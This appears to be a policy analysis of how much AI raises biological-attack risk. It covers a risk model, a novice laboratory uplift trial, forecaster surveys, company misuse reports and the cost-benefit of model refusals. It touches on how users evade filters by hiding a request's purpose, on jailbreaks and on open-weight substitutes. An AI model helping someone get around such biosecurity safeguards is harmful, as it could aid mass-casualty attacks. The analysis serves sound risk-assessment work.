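Righetti took one change directly from the trial result, raising the science graduates' rate of laboratory success from 1% to 11%. He made the other changes by judgment. He doubled the biologists' success rate, raised everyone else's tenfold, and doubled the rate of trying among people without doctorates, because more people might attempt something they expected to succeed at. He left the rate of operational success unchanged. Better planning should raise it, but the people newly enabled by AI would be less talented on average than those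 who could already make a virus, and he assumed that these effects cancel out.

The change the trial would measure raises the yearly chance to only 0.47%. Adding higher laboratory success in the other groups raises it to 0.69%, and adding the higher rate of attempts raises it to 1.14% (our arithmetic). About two-thirds of the rise therefore comes from judgments about what the trial result would imply for other people and their willingness to attack, which would still be open to dispute after the trial.

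In the discovery scenario, AI or another tool also helps identify viruses likely to cause a pandemic. The number of people able to make a virus stays the same, but the chance that a release becomes an epidemic rises from 20% to 30%, and the death toll rises from 2.5 million to 10 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic increases only slightly, to 1.3%, while yearly deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, mostly because each epidemic is deadlier. All these figures assume no new safeguards.

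Righetti had six subject experts and five superforecasters review the model in March and April 2025. They read a draft with his reasoning and gave a range for each input. After seeing the results the model calculated from those ranges, they gave overall estimates, which could differ from the model's. The table shows medians, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

| | Baseline | Coaching scenario | Discovery scenario |
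|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.40%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17–14.63%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, six experts | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 0.8% (0.09–7.2%) |
| Deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 52,000 (4,000–985,000) |
| Deaths per year, six experts | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) | 68,000 (3,000–1.1 million) |

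With the superforecasters included, the reviewers' median estimates at baseline were 0.1% a year (0.01–1%) and 2,000 deaths (100–68,000). In the coaching scenario, they were 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) and 8,000 deaths (550–250,000).

Righetti describes these medians as similar to his own, which is fair given how wide the intervals are. But the increase in deaths matters more than the level for a decision about refusals, and the estimates agree less on the increase. In the coaching scenario, his median rises by 12,000 deaths a year, the median for all reviewers by 6,000, and the experts' median by only 2,000 (our arithmetic). The experts' figures are also odd, since their median probability tripled while their median deaths rose by less than half. This can happen when the middle answer to each question comes from a different person.

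The review by 11 people is also a weaker check than its size suggests, because the reviewers had read his estimates before giving their own, which he acknowledges may have anchored them. Even so, some gave ranges for the same input that did not overlap. His baseline is close to the 0.3% in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, but this is not independent confirmation. He says he did not know that result when he made his estimate, but he drew on the same respondents' answers for several of his inputs.

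Much of the uncertainty in his estimates, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic, is common to the baseline and the coaching scenario and would move both results together. The overlap between the two intervals is therefore not evidence that AI might make no difference. For the same reason, the model is more informative about how many times larger the risk becomes than about how large it is.

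### Why the published figures do not multiply

Multiplying the published baseline probability by the published death toll gives 3,750 deaths a year (0.15% × 2.5 million), not 2,000. The same calculation gives 26,250 instead of 14,000 for the coaching scenario, and 130,000 instead of 52,000 for the discovery scenario (our arithmetic).

The published results come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which carries the uncertainty in the inputs through to the result. A computer draws a random value for each input, choosing likely values more often than unlikely ones, then multiplies the values and records the product. Righetti ran this 100,000 times. He calls the median of these products "expected deaths", and the 90% credible interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

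Multiplying the medians of skewed quantities does not generally give the median of their product. Suppose the yearly probability is equally likely to be 0.1%, 0.1% or 3%, and the death toll is equally likely to be 1 million, 1 million or 10 million. The medians are 0.1% and 1 million, and their product is 1,000 deaths a year. But the nine possible combinations give 1,000 four times, 10,000 twice, 30,000 twice and 300,000 once. The median of these products is 10,000, because more than half of the combinations include a high value for at least one input. If the inputs are independent, multiplying their means does give the mean of their product. Here the means are about 1.07% and 4 million, which gives about 42,700 deaths a year (our arithmetic).

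Lognormal distributions, whose logarithms form a bell curve, are an exception, because the medians of independent lognormal quantities do multiply. Many of the model's inputs are lognormal, which helps to explain the discrepancy. But the 2.5 million deaths do not appear to be a median. A lognormal distribution with a 90% interval from 100,000 to 10 million has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million. Multiplying 0.15% by 1 million gives 1,500, much closer to the published 2,000 (our arithmetic). The reader who got 3,750 had multiplied a median by a number close to a mean, so the result was neither a median nor a mean.

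A cost-benefit test needs the mean, not the median. The report does not give a mean for yearly deaths, but fitting a lognormal distribution to the published interval gives an approximate one. For the baseline, the natural logarithms of 146 and 35,000 are 4.98 and 10.46. Their midpoint corresponds to a median of about 2,260, close to the published 2,000, so the fit is reasonable. A 90% interval covers 3.29 standard deviations, so the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is 5.48 ÷ 3.29, or 1.67. For any lognormal distribution,

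**mean = median × exp(σ² ÷ 2)**

The multiplier here is 4.0, which gives a mean of about 9,000 deaths a year (our arithmetic).

The same method gives the coaching scenario a mean of about 79,000 deaths a year, or 58,000 if we apply the multiplier to the published median. Subtracting the corresponding baseline leaves an increase of roughly 50,000 to 70,000 deaths a year, compared with the published 12,000. Putting the report's rise in probability (0.9 percentage points) and 2.5 million deaths into the cost-benefit inequality gives 22,500 (our arithmetic), a third value from the same report for the harm that AI adds.

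We calculate that half of the fitted baseline mean comes from the top 5% of outcomes, which lie beyond the published interval. Righetti warned his reviewers about this with an example in which moving the upper end of the range from 1 million deaths to 10 million raised the average from 400,000 to 2.7 million. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a similar simulation method for AI risks, which they have tested mainly on cyberattacks. They acknowledge that it probably underestimates risks in which rare extreme outcomes matter most, and recommend modelling those outcomes separately.

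### When the steps depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid only if each one assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Someone who has managed to make a virus is probably more skilled and determined than most people, and so more likely to succeed at the later steps. Righetti therefore set the probability of operational success higher than he would for novices in general. One reviewer objected that the two steps were too intertwined to estimate separately.

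Ability also affects willingness, and an increase in willingness adds more risk when ability is higher. Doubling the rate of trying among people without doctorates adds only 0.04 percentage points to the yearly risk at today's ability levels, but 0.45 points at the ability levels in the coaching scenario (our arithmetic). Righetti's simulations show the same pattern on a larger scale. Raising only science graduates' laboratory success to 10% left the median below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising only their rate of trying to one per million left it below 33,000. With both changes, the median exceeded 100,000. A trial that measures only skill cannot detect a change in willingness, because its participants are not deciding whether to attempt an attack.

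Murray and colleagues identify the same gap in their own models, which do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although more people would probably try if success were more likely. Errors in the two estimates may also be correlated. If analysts underestimate how easy it is to make a virus, they may also underestimate how many people are trying. A correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of science graduates' laboratory success and their rate of trying would roughly double the mean number of attacks expected from that group, while leaving the median unchanged (our arithmetic). A cost-benefit test needs the mean, so ignoring such links distorts its result.

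Another objection to long chains of probabilities, made by Yudkowsky in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, is that they tend to make events look less likely than they are. His example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance of surviving each and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had passed four of them, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

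Yudkowsky blames three habits: people do not revise their views enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they prefer moderate probabilities even for stages that are nearly certain. Multiplying moderate probabilities across enough stages can make any outcome seem unlikely. Commenters on his post replied that breaking an event into stages is not itself a mistake, and one who had taken part in a forecasting project recalled that its best forecasters did this constantly.

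The criticism applies only partly to Righetti's model. He warned his reviewers about the fallacy and asked for an overall judgment as well as the inputs, so that they could give a different figure if the product of the inputs seemed wrong. Several did, but not by much. The preference for moderate figures could even bias this model upwards. Its smallest input is a few attempts per hundred million people a year, and someone reluctant to write down such a small number would choose one that is too high. The survey's very high answers on willingness may be an example. The risk of overlooking other routes is more serious, because the model deliberately leaves out several.

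More stages would not necessarily help. Murray and colleagues point out that narrow questions are easier to answer and show which step a safeguard would affect. But each expert may imagine a different way of completing a step, so the combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen. The team reduces this problem by drawing all the inputs for each simulation run from the same expert, which keeps that person's assumptions together.

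They also ask experts how an input would change at several levels of AI ability, which gives a curve instead of the two scenarios in Righetti's model. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) tried this approach on a cybersecurity test. A similar curve for biology would let a company update its estimate with each new model, though every point would still be an expert's judgment.

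### Risks outside the model

Righetti suggests treating his result as a lower limit on the total biological risk from AI systems that reach these abilities. The model leaves out states, organised groups, accidents and weapons that do not spread from person to person. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least capable today, so AI could change their abilities the most. According to several assessments he cites, states, and perhaps some smaller groups of trained scientists, could already make a dangerous virus. AI might add little to their chance of success, but it could increase the number of deaths if it made their weapons more deadly.

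Leaving out non-contagious agents probably matters less for the average. Most recorded biological terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019 involved such agents, and together they killed nine people. Righetti calculates that 1,000 expected deaths a year would require more than ten attacks a year, each killing over 100 people. He makes an exception for a very large release over a city, which US government analysts estimated in 1993 could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. However, he thinks only a better-funded group could carry one out.

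The model also barely covers biological design tools, specialised AI programs that help scientists design molecules and organisms. Participants in discussions summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) contrasted language models, which can make knowledge available to more people, with design tools, which may increase the harm that skilled attackers can do. The discovery scenario allows for such tools, but only when lone attackers use them. Their use by a state or a well-funded group would require a separate model, in which the number of capable people might hardly change and most of the added risk would come from a higher death toll.

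## Checking the estimates against trials and recorded misuse

Of the six inputs in Righetti's model, experiments can directly test only the share of people able to make a virus and how much AI raises that share. Researchers can recruit volunteers, give half of them an AI system and compare how many in each group complete a harmless version of the work. AI companies' records could provide some evidence on how often people try. Experiments cannot test whether a release would become an epidemic or how many people it would kill. The yearly chance of the whole sequence is so small that a few years without such an event would not show whether the estimate is right.

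Testing one input is still worthwhile because the estimates multiply their inputs together. If AI doubled the share of able people and changed nothing else, it would double the probability of an epidemic.

### The Active Site trial

The largest public trial of this kind took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 novices, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use LLMs as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

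The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff told them what to produce but not how to produce it, and the people judging the samples did not know which group each came from. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stand in for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

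The AI group could use the leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help without that safeguard. The result is evidence about Δp in the cost-benefit inequality, not about s.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
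| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Completed cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed cell culture, participants who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as favourable to AI as the one observed if AI had no effect. The trial showed no sign of a benefit on the core tasks. The cell culture result is more favourable to AI, and the AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. But the trial tested four tasks separately, and four independent tests would produce at least one P value below 0.05 about 19% of the time even if AI had no effect (our arithmetic).

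To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, a difference in the same direction as the cell culture result. After seeing the results, they also fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

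With only nine successes among 153 people, the trial provides little evidence about the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant about 12% of the AI group finishing. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would be without AI or multiplying it by 2.6.

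The trial's result is more informative in percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the AI group (our calculation). Righetti's coaching scenario assumed a rise of 10 points among science graduates over three months. The trial's participants and tasks differed somewhat from those in his scenario, but the result is evidence that mid-2025 models did not produce the rise he assumed.

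In his model, if AI multiplied laboratory success by the pooled estimate of 1.42 for everyone without a doctorate in biology, and changed nothing else, it would add 0.017 percentage points to the yearly risk. At the top of the credible interval, it would add 0.067 points. The coaching scenario adds 0.98 points (our arithmetic).

Some features of the trial make the task easier than a real attempt. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants practised the steps separately instead of completing one continuous project. Active Site also paid them by the hour with a bonus for finishing, whereas Righetti expects many would-be attackers to give up. The absolute success rates are therefore probably higher than they would be in real attempts. The ratio between the groups, which is what matters for marginal risk, is less clearly biased.

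### How forecasters reacted

Before anyone knew the result, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it.

| Median forecast of success on the core tasks | Internet only | AI and internet | Ratio (our arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
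| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters' predictions were closest to the actual success rates and the virologists' were furthest away, though the institute cautions that the groups were small and the differences between them uncertain. Yet the virologists' medians imply the smallest relative benefit from AI, close to the pooled estimate of 1.42. The virologists seem to have overestimated novices' success in general more than they overestimated how much AI helps. A cost-benefit calculation depends more on how much AI helps, so the table is weak grounds for preferring the superforecasters' views on marginal risk.

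Three months later the institute told the forecasters the result, and 65 of them answered again. Their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

These changes are small compared with the disagreement before the trial, when the middle half of the panel's estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%. The range narrowed in the second survey, but this does not show how much the forecasters learned from the trial. By then they had seen one another's answers as well as the trial result, and people often move towards a group's view whether or not it is right.

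The institute also asked what the forecasters would think if a repeat of the trial in 2026, with newer models, produced a different result.

| Success with AI in a repeat trial | Median probability of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

Each additional ten points of novice success corresponds to roughly 0.2 percentage points of yearly risk on this scale. In Righetti's coaching scenario, a ten-point rise in laboratory success and better attack planning together raise his published estimate by 0.9 points (our arithmetic). The comparison is loose, because the forecasters were considering outbreaks that were at least ten times as deadly or very costly, and nobody asked them to assume better planning. Still, they appear to think laboratory skill matters less than his model implies.

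The forecasters' answers are hard to reconcile. Before the trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. When asked to imagine 25% success in the repeat trial, the median forecaster put the risk at 0.7%. One explanation is that the imagined trial kept the internet group at 5%, so AI would have multiplied the success rate by five instead of about two. Another is that a jump from 5% to 25% in a year would suggest more rapid progress to come. Either way, a given success rate does not correspond to a fixed level of risk, so a company could not simply look up Δp in the table after running a new trial.

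The forecasters did not expect such a jump. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for a repeat in 2030.

### Models since the trial

Those predictions look low in the light of what went wrong in 2025. Novices may fail because they lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing something and is hard to write down, or because the AI gives them bad advice. Better models can fix the second problem without anyone becoming more dexterous. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), working with a fourth author from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to separate the two in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*

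They concentrated on the DNA assembly task, which begins with a design decision that participants could make entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so hands-on work appeared to be the main obstacle. But many had requested a mixture of right and wrong materials, and according to the notebooks, only 29 used a workable design in their last attempt. The success rate among those 29 was 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

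If all 60 had started from a workable design and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12 (our arithmetic). That is probably an upper estimate, since people who arrived at a good design may also have been better in the laboratory, and it covers only one of the three tasks. Even so, models available in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found, and they give better answers to badly worded questions. The same novices would probably do better with these models, though only another trial could show by how much.

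Tests on computers suggest larger gains. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study in which novices answered eight sets of biosecurity-related questions. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Using that ratio for laboratory success in Righetti's model, instead of 1.42, would make the risk added through novices 7.5 times as large, by our calculation. The Active Site trial is the better guide to this input, because answering a question about an experiment is not the same as performing it. But the gap between the two ratios shows how much the estimate depends on the kind of task a company chooses to test.

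In the months after the trial, Google tested Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 by having people try to get the models to help plan a biological threat. According to a February 2026 summary in Transformer, the models generally made experts faster but confused novices, partly by agreeing with their mistakes. Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift in such a test would translate to the real world.

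Models have advanced considerably since then. By August, Anthropic was describing Fable 5 as able to outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at RAND found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many test questions no longer distinguish between leading models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult questions thought to matter most for real-world risk. In November, OpenAI released a test of 100 tasks in which an AI has to interpret raw experimental data from ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that existing tests often use images chosen for publication, which may be less ambiguous than what a scientist sees at the bench. All this evidence is about the models alone and doesn't show what a novice could do with their help.

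A new laboratory trial would be slow but not extraordinarily expensive. In a post for the evaluation group METR (2026), Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, puts its cost at $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he estimates for one leading biology benchmark. The main obstacle is finding people able to run a trial. This one took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. Companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether cheaper tests are still a good guide.

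That arrangement depends on the company being able to reverse a release. If a later trial finds more uplift than expected, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs itself, but it cannot recall a model whose weights people have downloaded.

### Recorded misuse

Trials measure what people can do when researchers ask them to, but they don't show how many would try to cause harm. Analysts need evidence of behaviour outside experiments to learn that, and AI companies have some of it in their logs.

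Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of biological research that the company considered concerning, from activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of potential misuse of this kind.

Three of the cases involved research on contagious viruses. In one, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, and an investigation led to a reseller serving dozens of life scientists. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but safeguards limited the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In the third, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The other two cases involved toxins, which cannot start an epidemic because they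 do not spread from person to person.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these people intended harm. They were working scientists, and all five projects had possible medical or defensive uses. None of the cases is known to be the kind of attempt that Righetti's model counts, and none involved a lone novice. The cases are better evidence that skilled researchers want to use AI for dual-use work, sometimes while hiding their identities, than that anyone is preparing an attack. Anthropic also says they do not show that a threat is imminent.

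In principle, logs could still test Righetti's figures for how often people try. His rates imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, or 5.2 with AI coaching, if people who would fail try as often as people who would succeed. People able to carry out an attack would account for only 0.008 of these a year, or 0.057 with coaching (our arithmetic). A company that could see every attempt might therefore learn within a few years whether the overall rate was about right by counting failures, but it would learn almost nothing about how often capable people try, on which deaths depend.

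No company can see every attempt. Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models, not what they do with another company's model or one they run on their own computer. If a company had found five genuine attempts, the true number would be ten at a detection rate of one in two, and 500 at a rate of one in a hundred (our arithmetic). There is no independent count of attempts to calculate the detection rate from.

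The cases a company finds also differ from those it misses. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says the company finds misuse through automated detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources, each of which picks up some kinds of activity better than others. The people in the September report's biology cases were evading the company's regional restrictions, which gave investigators a reason to look at their accounts that had nothing to do with the science. Someone with an ordinary account in a permitted country would not give them that reason. The classifier also lets through much research on new toxins by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons.

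Concealment also distorts the sample. Anthropic observes that people who openly state a harmful purpose are usually unsophisticated, while more capable people can make each request look legitimate. A count of obvious attempts would therefore include too many novices, while a count of long investigations would include too many professionals.

Anthropic chose the published cases because they were notable and says they are not typical misuse. A more systematic search, covering 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Multiplying 35 by 12 to get a yearly rate would count long-running projects more than once, and the total would be of research projects, not attempts to cause an epidemic.

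### How far the evidence supports the sceptics

Sceptics argue that researchers have looked for uplift several times and found little. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) makes this case by reviewing studies in which people used LLMs to plan a biological attack on paper. One early study reported that LLMs would make dangerous knowledge widely accessible, but it had no comparison group using the internet. RAND then ran an exercise with 45 people, and OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology PhDs and 50 students. Neither found a statistically significant advantage over the internet alone. Anthropic reported minor uplift from Claude 3, but didn't give enough detail to judge whether it was significant.

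Peppin and colleagues added that getting information is only an early stage of an attack. A person would still need equipment, materials and practical skill, so even clearly better planning might barely change the chance of success. They concluded that the evidence available at the time did not support popular fears about AI and biological risk. The Active Site trial later found the same pattern in a laboratory, using models two generations ahead of GPT-4 and a larger sample than any earlier study.

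This record is evidence against high estimates of what AI had added by mid-2025, but it is weaker evidence for an estimate of zero. A result that is not statistically significant may mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one, and the trial's interval includes more than a doubling of novice success. Peppin and colleagues treated the early studies as exploratory and did not rule out greater uplift from later models.

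SecureBio's scientists dispute the importance of practical skill. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak et al., 2026) argues that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory technique, so inexperience is a poor defence to rely on. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult without a teacher, but very few people completed the whole sequence. A low barrier also does not by itself justify having AI models refuse questions. If novices can learn a technique from videos, which both groups rated as more useful than any single LLM, the baseline risk is higher than people thought, but the part that AI adds may be smaller.

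The trial may also have underestimated what AI could do for a determined user. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have commented on photographs of failed experiments. Righetti notes that many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and that outside developers could take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. But participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more practice might not have helped.

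The trial's most serious limitation is that it studied only novices. According to the 2026 review, people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise wrong answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI on cell culture work, but everyone in their trial had so little experience that a difference would have been hard to detect. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices.

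Righetti's model suggests that this matters for the estimate, because biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of its baseline risk. A 1.42-fold improvement in their laboratory success would add 0.05 percentage points to the annual risk, three times as much as the same improvement among everyone else (our arithmetic). Trained biologists might gain less than that because they already know much of what an AI could tell them, or more because they can make better use of its help. In his post for METR, Righetti urges researchers to start piloting studies of experts now and warns that these will be harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

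## Estimating how much risk a refusal removes

Refusals can prevent at most the harm that an AI ability adds, and will usually prevent less. Righetti's coaching scenario, in which AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, leaves out safeguards to help decision-makers judge what those safeguards would be worth. He writes that classifiers, filtered training data and controlled access can "substantially reduce risk", but does not estimate by how much. The share of risk removed is s in the cost-benefit inequality.

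*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out how a developer could calculate it. The developer estimates the risk that already exists without the model, the risk if it released the model with no safeguards, and the risk with safeguards in place. From these,

**s = (risk without safeguards − risk with safeguards) ÷ (risk without safeguards − risk without the model)**

The developer estimates the effect of the safeguards by testing how long users would need to find a way around them, then judging how many would-be attackers that effort would deter. If half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles, as Righetti assumes, a safeguard that added two weeks to six months of work would deter about 7% of them, and one that added six months would deter half (our arithmetic). The true effect could be larger, since an attacker who spends longer testing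 a company's filters is also more likely to attract its investigators' attention.

The value of s also depends on which attackers the refusals stop. Suppose they stop everyone except biologists with doctorates, who get round them or have trusted access. In Righetti's coaching scenario, s could still be as high as 87%, because most of the added risk comes from people without such training. If AI instead multiplied everyone's laboratory success by 1.42, the estimate from the Active Site trial, most of the added risk would come from the biologists, and the same refusals could remove only about a quarter of it (our arithmetic).

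### The survey's mitigation questions

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* contains some direct forecasts of what safeguards would achieve. Respondents assumed that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus, then considered two measures. The first combined a requirement that frontier models have closed weights, so that nobody outside the company can download them, with protection against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions. The second was laws in major economies requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

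In the 50% scenario, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% with neither measure and 0.4% with both, close to the 0.3% baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the two measures together also brought the risk close to baseline in the 10% scenario.

By the formula above, the two measures together remove 89% of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points, our arithmetic). But 89% is not the value of s for refusals alone, because the 0.4% also depends on DNA screening, and many splits between the two measures would produce the same 0.4%. The table shows three hypothetical splits, assuming that each measure removes a fixed share of the added risk the other leaves.

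| Share of added risk the AI measure removes alone | Share screening removes alone | Percentage points the AI measure removes if there is no screening | Percentage points it removes if screening is already in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85% | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 68% | 68% | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 85% | 30% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

All three rows end at 0.4%, but the AI measure contributes from 0.04 to 0.81 percentage points (our arithmetic). Even if we knew how well each measure worked alone, there would be no single correct way to divide the reduction between them. When the two measures are equally strong, the AI measure removes three times as much risk without screening as it does with screening already in place, because screening would have kept many of the same attackers from getting their DNA.

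An AI company therefore can't estimate what its refusals achieve without knowing how well screening works, and it does not control screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* reports that American suppliers screened largely by choice for decades, with no binding enforcement. The Biden administration then made federal funding conditional on buying from suppliers that comply with its screening framework, and a Trump executive order emphasised enforcement and wider coverage. If screening becomes more thorough, the same refusals will prevent fewer deaths.

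Screening also stops some attackers who never use AI, so the 89% figure is too high even for both measures together. If screening cut the risk without AI from 0.3% to 0.2%, AI would still account for 0.2 percentage points of the final 0.4%, and the two measures would have removed 79% of the added risk (our arithmetic).

The AI measure itself combines several rules and would bind every frontier developer. A single company that trains its own model to refuse adopts only a small part of it. The forecasts suggest that experts think a combination of strict rules could offset most of the danger, but they give only an upper limit on how much one company's refusals would reduce it.

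### How often models refuse dangerous requests

The amount of risk that refusals remove depends partly on how often models refuse. For the BioTIER benchmark, Marshall and colleagues wrote 398 prompts that a model should decline to answer for a general user, and ran each one ten times on 52 models from ten developers. The most cautious model refused 96.4% of the time and the least cautious 5.6%. Eight versions of Claude refused more than 90% of the time, while the highest rate among models with public weights was 47.1%. Only ten of the 398 prompts were refused by every model at least seven times out of ten.

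These rates can change quickly. The team retested four leading models in July, weeks after the first run. One refused 28 percentage points more often, two refused 12 and 15 points less often, and the fourth had hardly changed. An estimate of s made when a model is released may be wrong a month later, even if the model's name is the same.

There are reasons to expect s to be lower than the refusal rate. Marshall and colleagues tested only single questions in English and did not test jailbreaks. A user can also conceal the purpose of a request, as in the hidden-hazard tasks that Wintermute and colleagues gave to AI agents. The mistakes are also concentrated in one subject, which the BioTIER team does not name for safety reasons. It accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious BioTIER models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every question on it. If an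 attacker needed help only with that subject, a 96% refusal rate would remove very little risk.

The refusal rate could also understate how much risk refusals remove. BioTIER counts a response as an answer if it contains what the user asked for, even if it is incorrect or incomplete, so some of those answers would not have helped anyone. An attacker may need help with several steps. If they needed five answers and the model refused half of such requests at random, they would get all five only 3% of the time (our arithmetic). A mediocre refusal rate could therefore provide a lot of protection, as long as the attacker could not get the missing answers elsewhere.

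### When another model will answer

Suppose a safeguard blocks a share d of the dangerous help that a model would otherwise give, and a share r of the people it blocks get equivalent help elsewhere. Then

**s = d × (1 − r)**

BioTIER gives a rough idea of d for simple questions. r depends heavily on how soon a comparable model without effective safeguards becomes available. People can remove the guardrails from models with public weights, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes, so these models matter most here.

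The four-month lag that SecureBio reported matches Epoch AI's average for the period since January 2026, which is based on an index that combines many tests of general ability. The lag appears to be longer for cyberattack skills. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months in August, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave six to seven months in October. Neither the general index nor the cyber estimates measure the lag in biology, which could be longer or shorter.

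In the invented case used earlier to introduce the inequality, refusals prevent 599 expected deaths a year. Suppose another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model four months after the company releases its own, and four-fifths of the people the company blocks switch to it. Then s falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the refusals prevent about 120 deaths a year. At $10 million a death, their benefit drops from $6 billion a year to $1.2 billion, less than the $3 billion of research they cost.

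Over the first twelve months, s averages 0.23 and the refusals prevent about 280 deaths. The refusals would have prevented about 40 more deaths for each additional month before the open model appeared. We calculated all of these figures ourselves.

But scientists can switch to the open model too. If they recovered four-fifths of the lost research that way, the cost of refusing would fall to $0.6 billion a year and refusing would again be worthwhile. When attackers and scientists switch at the same rate, both sides of the inequality shrink in proportion and the decision stays the same. A company that cites open models as a reason to stop refusing therefore has to argue that these models are a better substitute for attackers than for scientists.

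### One company's refusals and a common rule

When several companies offer equally capable models, the effect of one company's refusals depends on what the others do. Suppose four companies each serve a quarter of the people seeking dangerous help, every refusal works, and half of those refused give up while the rest move to a company that will still answer.

| Companies that refuse | Share of the added risk removed (our arithmetic) | Share the latest company to join removes |
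|---|---|---|
| One | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Two | 25% | 12.5% |
| Three | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| All four | 100% | 62.5% |

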